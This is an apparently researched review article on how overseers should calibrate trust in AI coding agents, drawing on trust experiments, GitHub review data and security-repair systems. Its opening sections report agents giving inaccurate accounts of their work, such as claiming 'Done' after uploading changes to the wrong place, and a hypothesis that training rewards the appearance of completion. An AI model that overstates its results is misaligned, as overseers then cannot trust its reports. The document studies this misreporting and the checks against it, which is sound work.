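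Agents often don't state their confidence as a percentage, so overseers have to judge it from the final report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it classified overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". In 56 claims, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole task had succeeded, so a report can be accurate about one stage and wrong about the next.

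Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which asked agents to build and improve other agents, compared the agents' final reports with records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an overseer can usually believe an agent that reports a problem and should still check one that doesn't.

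*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training may reward the appearance of finished work. On easy tasks, doing the work and claiming to have done it go together, but on hard tasks, making the claim is much easier than doing the work. The study did not test this explanation.

### Recalibrating each stage

A team can correct an agent's confidence using its record. The standard method, Platt scaling, converts a confidence score s into a probability:

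p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ks + m))

The team chooses k and m so that the probabilities fit past results as closely as possible. In the 200-output example, a shared correction would change nothing, because 80% is right on average. Separate corrections would give 95% for flaw reports and 65% for patches, so the overseer could focus on the right stage. But these corrections can't improve the ranking within a stage, because a higher score still gives a higher probability.

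Researchers have studied calibration within single kinds of work for several years. *PACE-LM* (2023) estimated confidence in diagnoses of cloud outages. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) found calibration errors from 0.09 to 0.73 across code completion, function writing and program repair. Lin, Liu and colleagues report in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) that ordinary Platt scaling worked for most coding tasks in earlier studies but not for program repair.

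Lin, Liu and colleagues suspected that a single correction to a model's confidence scores was too coarse, so they grouped similar pieces of code and fitted a separate correction to each group. Across 14 models, this worked better than a shared correction, mainly for changes requested by code reviewers and less so for repairing bugs and vulnerabilities. They also found that the best starting score was the lowest probability the model gave to any single token (a word or fragment of code). This worked better than the model's average confidence in its output because most of a patch repeats existing code, which is easy to predict, and one bad edit can ruin the patch. This method requires access to the model's token probabilities, which not every provider supplies.

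To correct an agent's confidence separately at each stage, a team needs checked examples from each stage. If 65% of an agent's patches are correct, a random sample of 40 estimates that rate to within about 15 points, and a sample of 100 to within about 9. The team also has to check whether the patches are correct, not just whether they pass the crash test. For Codex on PatchBench, a correction based only on that test would leave its confidence almost 40 points too high. A new model or a different kind of program may require new examples.

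Ranking outputs more accurately within a stage requires better information about each one. Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, found that scoring each step generally detected errors better than scoring the whole answer, raising AUROC by up to 15% in relative terms. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a small model to predict at each step whether its attempt would succeed. AUROC rose from near 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85 in simple games and a simulated online shop. The trained agent could predict from the first step which tasks it would probably fail, but was less accurate at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. If these results carried over to software repair, such predictions would help an overseer decide which flaws to give to a person, but would be less useful for choosing between patches for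 the same flaw.

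## Experiments on how people trust a system with good and bad parts

Measuring an agent's success rate at each stage helps an overseer only if she then trusts each stage accordingly. Psychologists have tested whether people do this with warning systems, drones and smart-home controls. In most of these experiments, one faulty part lowered people's trust in parts that worked perfectly. Experiments with language models suggest that people's trust in an AI's good work can also extend to work it does badly.

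Researchers distinguish component-specific trust, where a person's trust in each part depends only on how that part performs, from system-wide trust, where one part's performance also changes the person's trust in the others.

A person can recognize that one part of a system is more reliable than another and still misjudge the size of the difference. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how precisely trust reflects differences in ability. If 95% of an agent's flaw reports are correct but only 60% of its patches are, an overseer who trusts the reports only slightly more than the patches has poor resolution.

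### A simulated factory

In early experiments from the 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which the operator could control by hand or leave to a machine. One subsystem sometimes failed to act, while the other two worked perfectly. Operators could lose trust in the faulty subsystem without losing trust in the others, a pattern known as component-specific trust (described in Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022, *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*).

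Lee and See caution that how finely people distinguish between a system's parts depends on the information they see and their goals. They also describe how distrust can persist after its cause is gone. An operator can watch some kinds of automation without relying on them, such as a display that highlights possible targets. But she can see how well an automatic pump controller works only while it is running, so if she switches it off, she won't notice when it improves. Similarly, an overseer who stops asking an agent for patches won't find out that a newer model writes better ones.

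### Gauges with automatic warnings

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, got a different result from Lee and Moray. They had 36 people watch two gauges for faults during a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had its own automatic aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants combined their experience of both aids into one estimate of how reliable the whole system was, instead of judging each aid separately.

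Keller and Rice also addressed the question in a journal article, *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that the aids in that work were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, and that participants could follow or ignore their advice. The sample was small and came from one university. There were only two gauges, so the faulty aid made up half the system, which may have made it seem reasonable to be suspicious of the whole system.

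In later experiments, the faulty part was a smaller share of the whole. Rice and colleagues describe one by Rice and Geels with four gauges, three of which had perfect aids. This experiment left out the flying task, and the faulty aid missed real problems instead of raising false alarms. Trust was still system-wide. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark then used eight gauges, and in some conditions the aid for one of them was right 70% of the time. The effect persisted, and it was stronger when the faulty aid raised false alarms than when it missed problems. If people react to agents in the same way, reporting flaws that don't exist will damage trust in an agent's other work more than missing real ones.

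A single estimate for the whole system makes people trust the good parts too little and the bad part too much. If one aid is perfect and another is right 75% of the time, someone who averages the two will rate both at 87.5%, which is 12.5 points too low for the first and 12.5 points too high for the second. With seven perfect aids and one that is right 70% of the time, the average is about 96%, which underrates the seven by only 4 points but overrates the faulty one by 26. The participants may not have averaged exactly like this, but the arithmetic shows why it is easy to overtrust one weak stage among many strong ones.

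### Telling people how accurate each part is

One possible remedy is to tell people how reliable each part is. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, tested this with four gauges whose aids were right either 70% or 100% of the time. Information about the aids and feedback on results improved people's overall performance. But how often they agreed with each aid showed that their trust was still largely system-wide.

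*Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) reports an experiment with a more realistic task. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) describes what appears to be the same experiment more fully. Each of 161 students supervised four simulated drones, which flew to targets on their own and labelled the vehicles there as enemy or friendly. The student could accept a label at once or first look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. All four drones were always right for some students, while for others one drone was right 70% of the time and the other three were always right.

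The researchers told some students each drone's accuracy in advance and gave them feedback after every answer. Without this information, students who had a faulty drone trusted and checked all four drones about equally. So they spent time checking drones that never made a mistake and had less reason to look closely at the faulty one.

Students who had the information gave the faulty drone a lower trust rating than the others. However, Walliser and colleagues report that even these students trusted the perfect drones less when one of the four was faulty. They also checked more labels and took longer over them. Although the information led students to rate the drones differently, Shaw found that this did not improve their performance.

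A display of an agent's accuracy at each stage might have the same limited effect. An overseer could agree that the patches are the weak point and still check every stage equally. If a team wants her to check more patches, a rule about how many to check may work better.

Making the parts look different didn't lead people to trust each one separately either. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Kluck and colleagues in which some participants supervised four drones of different colours, sizes and wing shapes. Their trust was as system-wide as that of participants whose drones looked alike. Lopez and colleagues suspect that people noticed the differences but still thought of each machine as just another drone.

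### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues tried to make the parts seem like separate individuals. In their experiment, 82 students adjusted the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a different assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. Everything worked for 12 rounds. In the next 48 rounds, the living-room control worked 60% of the time, while the other three always worked. The students rated their trust in each room's control from 0 to 100 after each phase. The table averages the ratings for the three rooms whose controls always worked.

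| Group | Living room, before | Living room, after | Other rooms, before | Other rooms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voice | 47 | 21 | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices | 45 | 24 | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only for the faulty living room, which fits component-specific trust. With one voice, trust in the other rooms rose. The living room's failures seem to have made them look better by comparison. Lopez and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the same kind of contrast.

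Lopez and colleagues conclude that separate voices encouraged component-specific trust, but the group that heard one voice arguably judged the system better. It rated the rooms with working controls 44 points above the faulty one, while the group that heard four voices rated them only 18 points higher. The working controls never failed, so the one-voice group's rating of 65 was also closer to the truth than the four-voice group's 42. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that the one-voice group may have been correcting its trust. An overseer deciding what to check needs to trust the good parts much more than the bad ones, and keeping her trust in the good parts constant doesn't guarantee that.

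The students also acted differently from what they said. Once the automation became unreliable in the living room, students across both groups used it less there and more in the other rooms, and the number of voices didn't significantly affect this shift. In the drone experiment, by contrast, people rated the parts differently but didn't perform better. An overseer's stated trust in each stage may therefore be a poor guide to how she will divide her checking.

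Lopez and colleagues suggest two reasons why some experiments find component-specific trust and others do not. The first is how much freedom participants have. Their students had a single easy task, no deadline and no penalty for mistakes, whereas many experiments that found system-wide trust set a time limit, a hard task or a second task. The second is how much experience participants have with the system. Three of the few experiments that found component-specific trust, including those by Lee and Moray, ran over several days, while most experiments give people less than an hour. For a security engineer with a long backlog and months of experience with the same agent, the first explanation predicts system-wide trust and the second predicts component-specific trust.

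### When distrust should spread

Losing trust in several parts after one fails can be reasonable. In an online survey by Rice and colleagues, 94 people imagined being on a flight. Those who read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake reported less trust in the masks and in other equipment, such as the autopilot and landing gear. In a second survey, 120 people imagined driving a rental car. A faulty low-fuel light lowered trust in the car's other devices, including the cruise control and antilock brakes.

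The researchers looked for traits that predicted who would lose trust in the other devices. Age, income and familiarity with automation did not predict this. People who tend to feel more negative when automation fails lost more trust, but this tendency explained only about a fifth of the variation.

The participants knew nothing about the reliability of the other equipment, so some loss of trust was reasonable. A false alarm on a plane could indicate poor maintenance, which might affect the landing gear too. But in the gauge experiments, people could learn from experience that the other aids worked.

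An AI agent is more like the plane in that the same model often does every stage. If its flaw report names a function that doesn't exist, the model may have misread the program, and the same mistake may affect its patch. How much an error in one stage should lower an overseer's trust in the others depends on how often errors at different stages occur together. A team can check this in its own records.

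### Inferring what a language model can do

Language models do more varied work than watching gauges, so people have to guess which tasks resemble one another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and asked them to revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, in subjects from mathematics to law.

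When the researchers paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimate. Trust seems to spread mainly between questions that people consider related. For example, a wrong answer about chemistry was likely to change expectations about a question on metabolism, but a right answer about a television comedy did not affect expectations about arithmetic.

Wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people's estimates would change. For random pairs of questions, the predicted probability of a change averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Difficulty also seemed to matter. A right answer to an easy question about colour had little effect on expectations about a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer to the easy question had a larger effect.

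People's inferences were sometimes badly wrong. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly worked out an economic quantity but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football match but failed on an almost identical question about another. In both cases, people who had seen the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

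Vafa and colleagues then tested whether better models lead people to better expectations. They compared eight models using this score for each prediction:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's estimate of the probability that it is right, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. Someone who weights wrong answers this way should use the model when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% if α is 1 and 99% if α is 99. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from zero to one.

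At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) and the much weaker Alpaca lowest (0.466). At the 99% threshold, Alpaca scored highest (0.392) and GPT-4 lowest (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that a capable model's right answers can make people too confident about what else it can do, which matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

The evidence for this reversal is fairly weak. The scores at the 99% threshold are close together, and they use BERT's predictions of what people would believe after seeing one answer, whereas people who work with a model for weeks see many more. All eight models are also now old.

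But the argument doesn't depend on those scores. Vafa and colleagues give an example of two models that can both do arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who sees that the first model is limited gives it only arithmetic, and it makes no mistakes. She trusts the second with all her mathematics, and it gets some wrong, although it can do more than the first. Similarly, if an agent became better at finding flaws but no better at fixing them, and the overseer stopped checking its fixes because of its discoveries, more bad patches could end up in released software.

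### Consultants beyond the AI's ability

Skilled people can do worse work with an AI than without one if they trust it with the wrong task. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School led an experiment with management consultants and first released the results in 2023. A journal published the study in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). On 18 realistic tasks that the AI could do well, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks on average and worked 25.1% faster.

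The researchers also chose a task on which the AI would give a convincing but wrong answer. Consultants without AI solved it 84% of the time, compared with 60% to 70% for those with AI. MIT Sloan puts the average drop at 19 percentage points and reports that even to highly skilled workers, it was not obvious which tasks the AI could do. The AI could do well on one task and fail at another that seemed equally difficult to them.

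This is stronger evidence about professionals than the gauge experiments, because the consultants were doing work like their own. But it doesn't show that trust spread from one task to another, since the consultants may have relied on the AI only because this answer was persuasive. The researchers also found it hard to design a task that the AI of 2023 would fail and consultants would solve, so a current model might well pass the same test.

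### Separate parts and connected stages

The experiments with gauges, drones and lights differ from the supervision of AI agents. Many participants were students with little experience of the system, who may judge it differently from working developers. Their tasks also had clear answers. When the living-room lights failed, for instance, the assistant told the student. A bad patch that passes its tests comes with no such message, so an overseer may never lose trust in the agent's patches, let alone in its flaw reports. The finding that distrust spreads is therefore more relevant to errors an overseer can easily notice, such as reports of flaws that don't exist.

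The parts in these experiments also worked side by side, so an error by one drone did not cause an error by another. In a pipeline, each stage works on the output of the one before. In the cloud-repair tests by Clark and colleagues, Claude Code repaired 84% of faults after a correct diagnosis but only 54% after a wrong one. An engineer who notices a wrong diagnosis should trust the repair that follows less. This drop in trust would count as system-wide trust under the definition used for gauges and drones, and researchers usually treat system-wide trust as an error.

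The same wrong diagnosis is a much weaker reason to doubt the agent's repair of an unrelated fault. A good overseer would therefore need to distinguish between individual cases as well as between stages. None of the experiments described here tested whether people can do this, which would require letting errors pass from one stage to the next and recording which later outputs people stop trusting.

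## How developers review the work of coding agents

Software companies and GitHub record some of developers' decisions about how closely to check a coding agent. These records cover real work, unlike the experiments with gauges and drones, but they rarely show which of the agent's outputs were wrong. They show that people check some kinds of work much more than others, but not that people check most where agents make the most serious mistakes.

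### Approving actions and interrupting them

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could also let it run without asking and interrupt it if something looked wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does from a user's message until it next stops.

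The rates of automatic approval and interruption can rise together because users who approve each action can refuse a bad one and rarely need to interrupt, while users who let the agent run have to interrupt to stop it. Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors they catch. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped Claude because they already had the help they needed. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to delegate from the start.

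People were less involved when agents did harder work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. If agents make more mistakes on complex tasks, those tasks need more checking. But approving every step is impractical when there are hundreds, and a customer may review the finished work where Anthropic can't see it.

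### Permission prompts as a check

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful user would approve nearly everything if nearly every command were harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

In a more informative experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt during each tester's coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers might do better on their own projects, where they have more to lose than the testers did in a test environment. Still, the decline fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention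 to what they approve.

Many users had already stopped reading the permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts, by default, with an automatic check that blocks risky actions, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, but this comparison doesn't measure how often it blocks safe ones. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, says its own automatic check blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats.

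Users review plans much more closely than individual permission requests. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of the permission requests.

### Which decisions developers keep

People also make most of the planning decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

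This clear division of labour by stage doesn't necessarily reflect a judgement about where Claude is reliable. Only the user knows what she wants, so she would have to make many of the planning decisions even if the agent never made a mistake.

People who seemed to know more about the task delegated more. Each message from an expert led Claude to take about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Users with at least intermediate expertise reached verified success in 28% to 33% of their sessions, compared with 15% for novices. Expertise may help people see what they can safely delegate. However, the classifier rated expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went smoothly could make its user look more expert.

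Some developers decide how closely to supervise an agent by who would suffer from a mistake. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer named Kai who lets Claude write all his code without asking for permission. When Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he goes back to requiring permission and reads each review before it is sent. Kai is a single satisfied customer quoted in promotional material, but his rule considers how much harm an error would do as well as how likely it is.

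### Acceptance by type of change

On GitHub, a developer or agent proposes a change by opening a pull request, and the project's maintainers either merge it into the code or close it. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced AIDev, a dataset of 456,535 pull requests by five coding agents. *AIDev* (2026) describes a later version with 932,791 pull requests. Most of the studies below use a subset of pull requests from popular projects, which ends in summer 2025, so they describe agents much weaker than today's.

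Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* that maintainers merged 71% of the 33,596 pull requests in that subset. The merge rate was 84% for documentation, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for changes meant to speed up a program.

Coding agents' documentation changes are accepted more often than their bug fixes or performance changes, even among pull requests that someone other than the creator has reviewed or commented on. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,156 such closed pull requests and found acceptance rates of 82% for documentation, 66% for bug fixes and 55% for performance. These rates were close to those found before pull requests without a review or comment were excluded. Unreviewed changes therefore don't account for the gap, although reviewers may still apply a lower standard to documentation.

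Li and colleagues found that maintainers accepted 88.6% of documentation changes by Codex and 76.5% of those by people, so Codex's high rate isn't only due to documentation being easier for everyone to get accepted. For new features, bug fixes and performance, changes by all the agents were accepted less often than those by people.

### Do reviewers look harder where agents fail?

If they did, changes with low acceptance rates should attract more comments. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) counted the comments on each type of change. The table shows GitHub's Copilot and Cognition's Devin, the two agents whose work drew the most comments from people.

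| Type of change | Copilot: merged | Copilot: human comments per change | Devin: merged | Devin: human comments per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated build and test set-up | 63% | 1.16 | 61% | 0.76 |
| Documentation | 61% | 1.85 | 71% | 1.00 |
| Build system | 50% | 1.55 | 58% | 0.28 |
| Restructuring code | 48% | 1.38 | 57% | 1.04 |
| Routine maintenance | 44% | 0.79 | 57% | 0.60 |
| Bug fixes | 42% | 1.04 | 43% | 0.32 |
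| New features | 38% | 1.67 | 54% | 0.81 |
| Tests | 37% | 1.50 | 50% | 0.44 |
| Performance | 27% | 1.61 | 35% | 0.40 |

Types of work with lower acceptance rates didn't receive more comments. For example, Devin's documentation received three times as many comments as its bug fixes, although maintainers rejected the bug fixes about twice as often.

This doesn't prove that reviewers neglected the bug fixes. A comment often helps make a promising change acceptable, while a maintainer can close a hopeless one without writing anything. Comments were also rare overall. In the whole subset, 90.6% of pull requests had none, as did 98.2% of those from Codex.

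Developers show stronger signs of extra care when reviewing security work. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests by agents. Those that maintainers had merged or rejected were open for a median of 3.92 hours, compared with 0.11 hours for other agent changes. They received an average of 2.5 comments versus 1.0, and maintainers merged 61.5% of them versus 77.3%.

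The size of the changes may explain much of the difference in acceptance. Among pull requests with descriptions of up to 69 words, maintainers merged security changes about as often as others. Among those with longer descriptions, they merged 53.4% of security changes and 60.2% of the rest, and took a median of 16.5 hours to close the security changes and 5.7 hours to close the rest. But description length is a crude measure of size, and Codex writes much shorter descriptions than Copilot or Claude Code, so the two groups may partly reflect which agent wrote the change rather than how large it was.

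Reviewers also took longer over security changes by people (7.00 hours) than over other human changes (4.41 hours), so the extra time may reflect the security subject matter more than distrust of agents.

Among the four categories of security work, those that took longer to close weren't consistently rejected more often. Vulnerability fixes had the lowest acceptance rate, 53.9%, but closed in a median of 3.35 hours. New security features took a median of 9.95 hours, and maintainers merged 64.6% of them.

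A long delay may also mean only that no reviewer was free. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that details available when a pull request opens, including its text and size, only modestly explained how many comments it received or how long it took to merge. The paper suggests that reviewers' availability and each project's habits matter a great deal.

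### Easy tasks, private checks and accepted mistakes

Developers choose which tasks to give an agent, so acceptance rates partly reflect those choices. Li and colleagues found that documentation made up 21.3% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 7.8% of people's. An agent given more documentation tasks will have a higher overall acceptance rate even if it is no better at any type of task. Comparing agents within one type of change helps, but developers may still keep the harder bugs for themselves.

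Siddiq and colleagues report that 22 of the 2,807 projects supplied half of the pull requests, and that a single project supplied 8,913, more than a quarter. The averages may therefore reflect the habits of a few maintainers.

Developers may check an agent's pull request without leaving comments. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) reports that many agent pull requests come from the account of a developer who often works on the project. That developer may have read the code before submitting it. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examined 2,729 merged pull requests in which nobody had asked Copilot for further work, and found that developers had added their own changes to 38% of them.

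It isn't clear whether people review agents' work less than each other's. Li and colleagues found that 58.2% of agent pull requests had no explicit review, compared with 75.3% of human ones, and automatic reviewers accounted for only part of the difference. But *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026), which used a newer version of the dataset, found that the odds of human review were 64% lower for agent pull requests after adjusting for change size, project popularity and other factors. The two studies cover different projects and count reviews differently.

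Rejection is a poor measure of error. Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 rejected pull requests. They classified 228 as abandoned without meaningful human attention and 142 as duplicates of other work. Another 99 failed automated checks, and only 19 were rejected mainly because the implementation was incorrect.

A merged change can still be wrong. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later changes that repaired a mistake in a merged one. Within 30 days, 3.7% of agents' merged changes were fixed this way, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39. These rates are low, but they include only mistakes that somebody noticed and repaired within a month.

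### Matching checks to errors and costs

Trust is well placed when an overseer spends her checking time where it prevents the most harm. For one output, a simple estimate is:

benefit per minute = P(wrong) × P(check catches the error) × cost of the error ÷ minutes needed

Suppose 5% of an agent's flaw reports are wrong and each mistake wastes one hour, while 35% of its patches are wrong and each mistake wastes ten hours. If the checks are equally quick and effective, checking a patch saves 70 times as much time on average as checking a report. Even if a patch takes ten times as long to check, checking patches still saves seven times as much time per hour of checking.

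To find out whether developers work this way, researchers would need the error rate, the harm errors cause and the amount of checking for each stage of the same work. None of these datasets contains all three. The attention people give to plans fits the rule, because a bad plan can spoil everything that follows, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were wrong. The extra time reviewers spend on security changes fits the part of the rule about harm. The evidence is weaker for changes that also alter the infrastructure a program runs on, where a mistake can cause an outage. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* compared 687 matched pairs of agent changes and found that the share merged without any outside comment or review fell only from 47.2% to 43.1% when infrastructure was involved. The effect was not consistent across the paper's two datasets.

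People missed most of the dangerous commands in the permission experiment, the only one of these studies in which the researchers knew the right answer for every case.

Reviewers may also lack good cues. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared four signals visible when a change was merged and found almost no overall difference between agent changes that later needed a fix and those that did not. The number of commits, or separately saved steps, was more useful within a single project. A pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix, so a high number of commits is a reason to look again before merging.

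## Repair systems that check each stage separately

Developers who review an agent's finished change have few reliable signs of whether it is wrong, so some companies have built systems that check the agent's work at several stages before a person sees it. Each stage check tests or reviews one stage's output before the next stage relies on it. Google DeepMind's CodeMender and OpenAI's Codex Security (formerly Aardvark) both try to confirm that a flaw is real, test the fix, and leave the final decision to a developer. Neither company reports how many bad patches get past these checks. In an experiment with a similar research system, patches made with checks at each stage blocked more attacks than patches written in a single pass, but cost more than four times as much.

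### How CodeMender verifies and fixes a flaw

*Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes an agent that Google was using to repair open-source programs. It runs on Gemini models and uses a debugger and a code browser to look for a flaw's cause. In one case, the crash report showed a heap buffer overflow, in which a program uses memory beyond the end of a block, but the mistake was in how the program tracked nested XML elements while reading a file. PatchBench consists of flaws like this, where the crash and the mistake are in different places.

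CodeMender can test a patch by fuzzing the program, comparing the old and new versions on the same inputs, or using a solver, which works out mathematically whether a condition can ever be true. A critique tool based on a language model highlights the differences between the original and modified code and looks for regressions, meaning functions that the change broke. CodeMender can also have a language model judge whether the two versions are functionally equivalent. In one example, the judge reported a failure and the agent corrected its patch. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project.

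Equivalence is hard to judge because a correct fix may need to change the program's output, and outside a benchmark there is no reference fix to show which changes are right.

Google began offering CodeMender to customers as a preview in July 2026. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* lists three commands:

- "Find" scans the code for flaws. Customers can also import a list of flaws from another scanner.
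- "Verify" builds the program and tries to exploit each flaw.
- "Fix" writes a patch and tests it.

Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) add in *Now in preview* that the exploits run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the customer manages. A language model judges whether the patch disrupts existing functions, and a developer must approve the patch before it enters the project's code. Because the commands are separate, a customer can inspect each command's output before running the next and can choose a different model for each.

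As with the alarms in DARPA's competition, a working exploit can confirm a flaw, but a failed attempt can't rule one out. Logic bugs, which break the program's own rules, for example by letting a user open someone else's file, are especially hard to confirm by running the program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that they rarely cause the kinds of failure that automatic tools detect. To verify one, an agent has to know what the program should have done. CodeMender uses verification partly to decide which flaws to fix first, so it may leave real logic bugs until last.

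The research system in *Verify Before You Fix* (2026) is stricter and attempts a repair only after an exploit has worked. After each patch, the detector that flagged the original code examines the new version. If it still finds a flaw, the repair model tries again, up to five times. A person then receives the unsolved cases, along with every patch and the reason the system rejected it. This record could save the reviewer a lot of time. The final check is weaker, because a patch could pass by only making the flaw harder for the detector to recognise.

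CodeMender can also rewrite code so that a whole class of flaws becomes harmless. Google used it to add annotations to parts of libwebp, an image library in which attackers had exploited an overflow to break into iPhones. The annotations make the compiler insert bounds checks. According to Popa and Flynn, the checks would have made that overflow and most others in the annotated code impossible to exploit. Nobody has to find each overflow first, so this kind of repair doesn't depend on the detection stage.

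### Codex Security and its record of missing proof

OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes a similar sequence with an extra first step. The agent, Aardvark, reads the whole project and writes a threat model, which describes what the program must protect and how it is designed to do so. It then checks each code change against the threat model and tries to trigger any suspected flaw in a sandbox. Codex writes a patch, Aardvark scans it, and a person reviews it.

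Aardvark became Codex Security in March 2026. Users can now edit the threat model, and the system revises it when they correct a severity rating. Checking the threat model could be very useful to an overseer, because it is short compared with the code and a mistake in it can affect every later stage. Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical without explicit guidance. The security documentation of one project, the cryptography library PyCA, greatly reduced false alarms.

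OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* says the system tests findings in a sandbox "where possible", so some findings reach the user without this check. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* describes the fixing stage. When feasible, the agent writes a regression test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. If it can't safely create a reliable test, it records what remains unproven. An engineer then decides whether to apply the patch.

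| Step | CodeMender | Codex Security |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the flaw | Tries to exploit it in a sandbox | Tries to trigger it in a sandbox, where possible |
| Testing the patch | Runs tests on the patched program | Adds a before-and-after test, where feasible |
| Second judgement | A model judges whether existing functions still work | In the Aardvark version, the agent that found the flaw scans the patch |
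| Approval | Developer approves before the code changes | Engineer decides whether to apply the patch |

The record of which patches lack proof could help an overseer choose which ones to read, because agents tend to claim success in their ordinary reports whether or not the work is right. A passing regression test, like a blocked proof of concept, covers only one example.

### What the companies publish

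Most published results measure how much the systems find or fix. In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code. Popa and Flynn don't say how many patches the human reviewers rejected, so readers can't calculate a success rate. The July announcement quotes satisfied customers but gives no error rates.

Aardvark's first stage had 92% recall on the known and planted flaws in a set of test projects, but OpenAI gives no matching figure for patches. By March 2026, OpenAI reported that false positives had fallen by more than half and exaggerated severity ratings by more than 90%, but it didn't publish the starting rates. Falling from 40% to 20% and from 4% to 2% would both count as halving, yet an overseer would treat the two systems very differently.

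In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported that people had marked more than 70,000 Codex Security findings as fixed, while an automatic process had judged more than 500,000 to be fixed, about seven times as many. OpenAI doesn't explain how the process decides or how often it is wrong.

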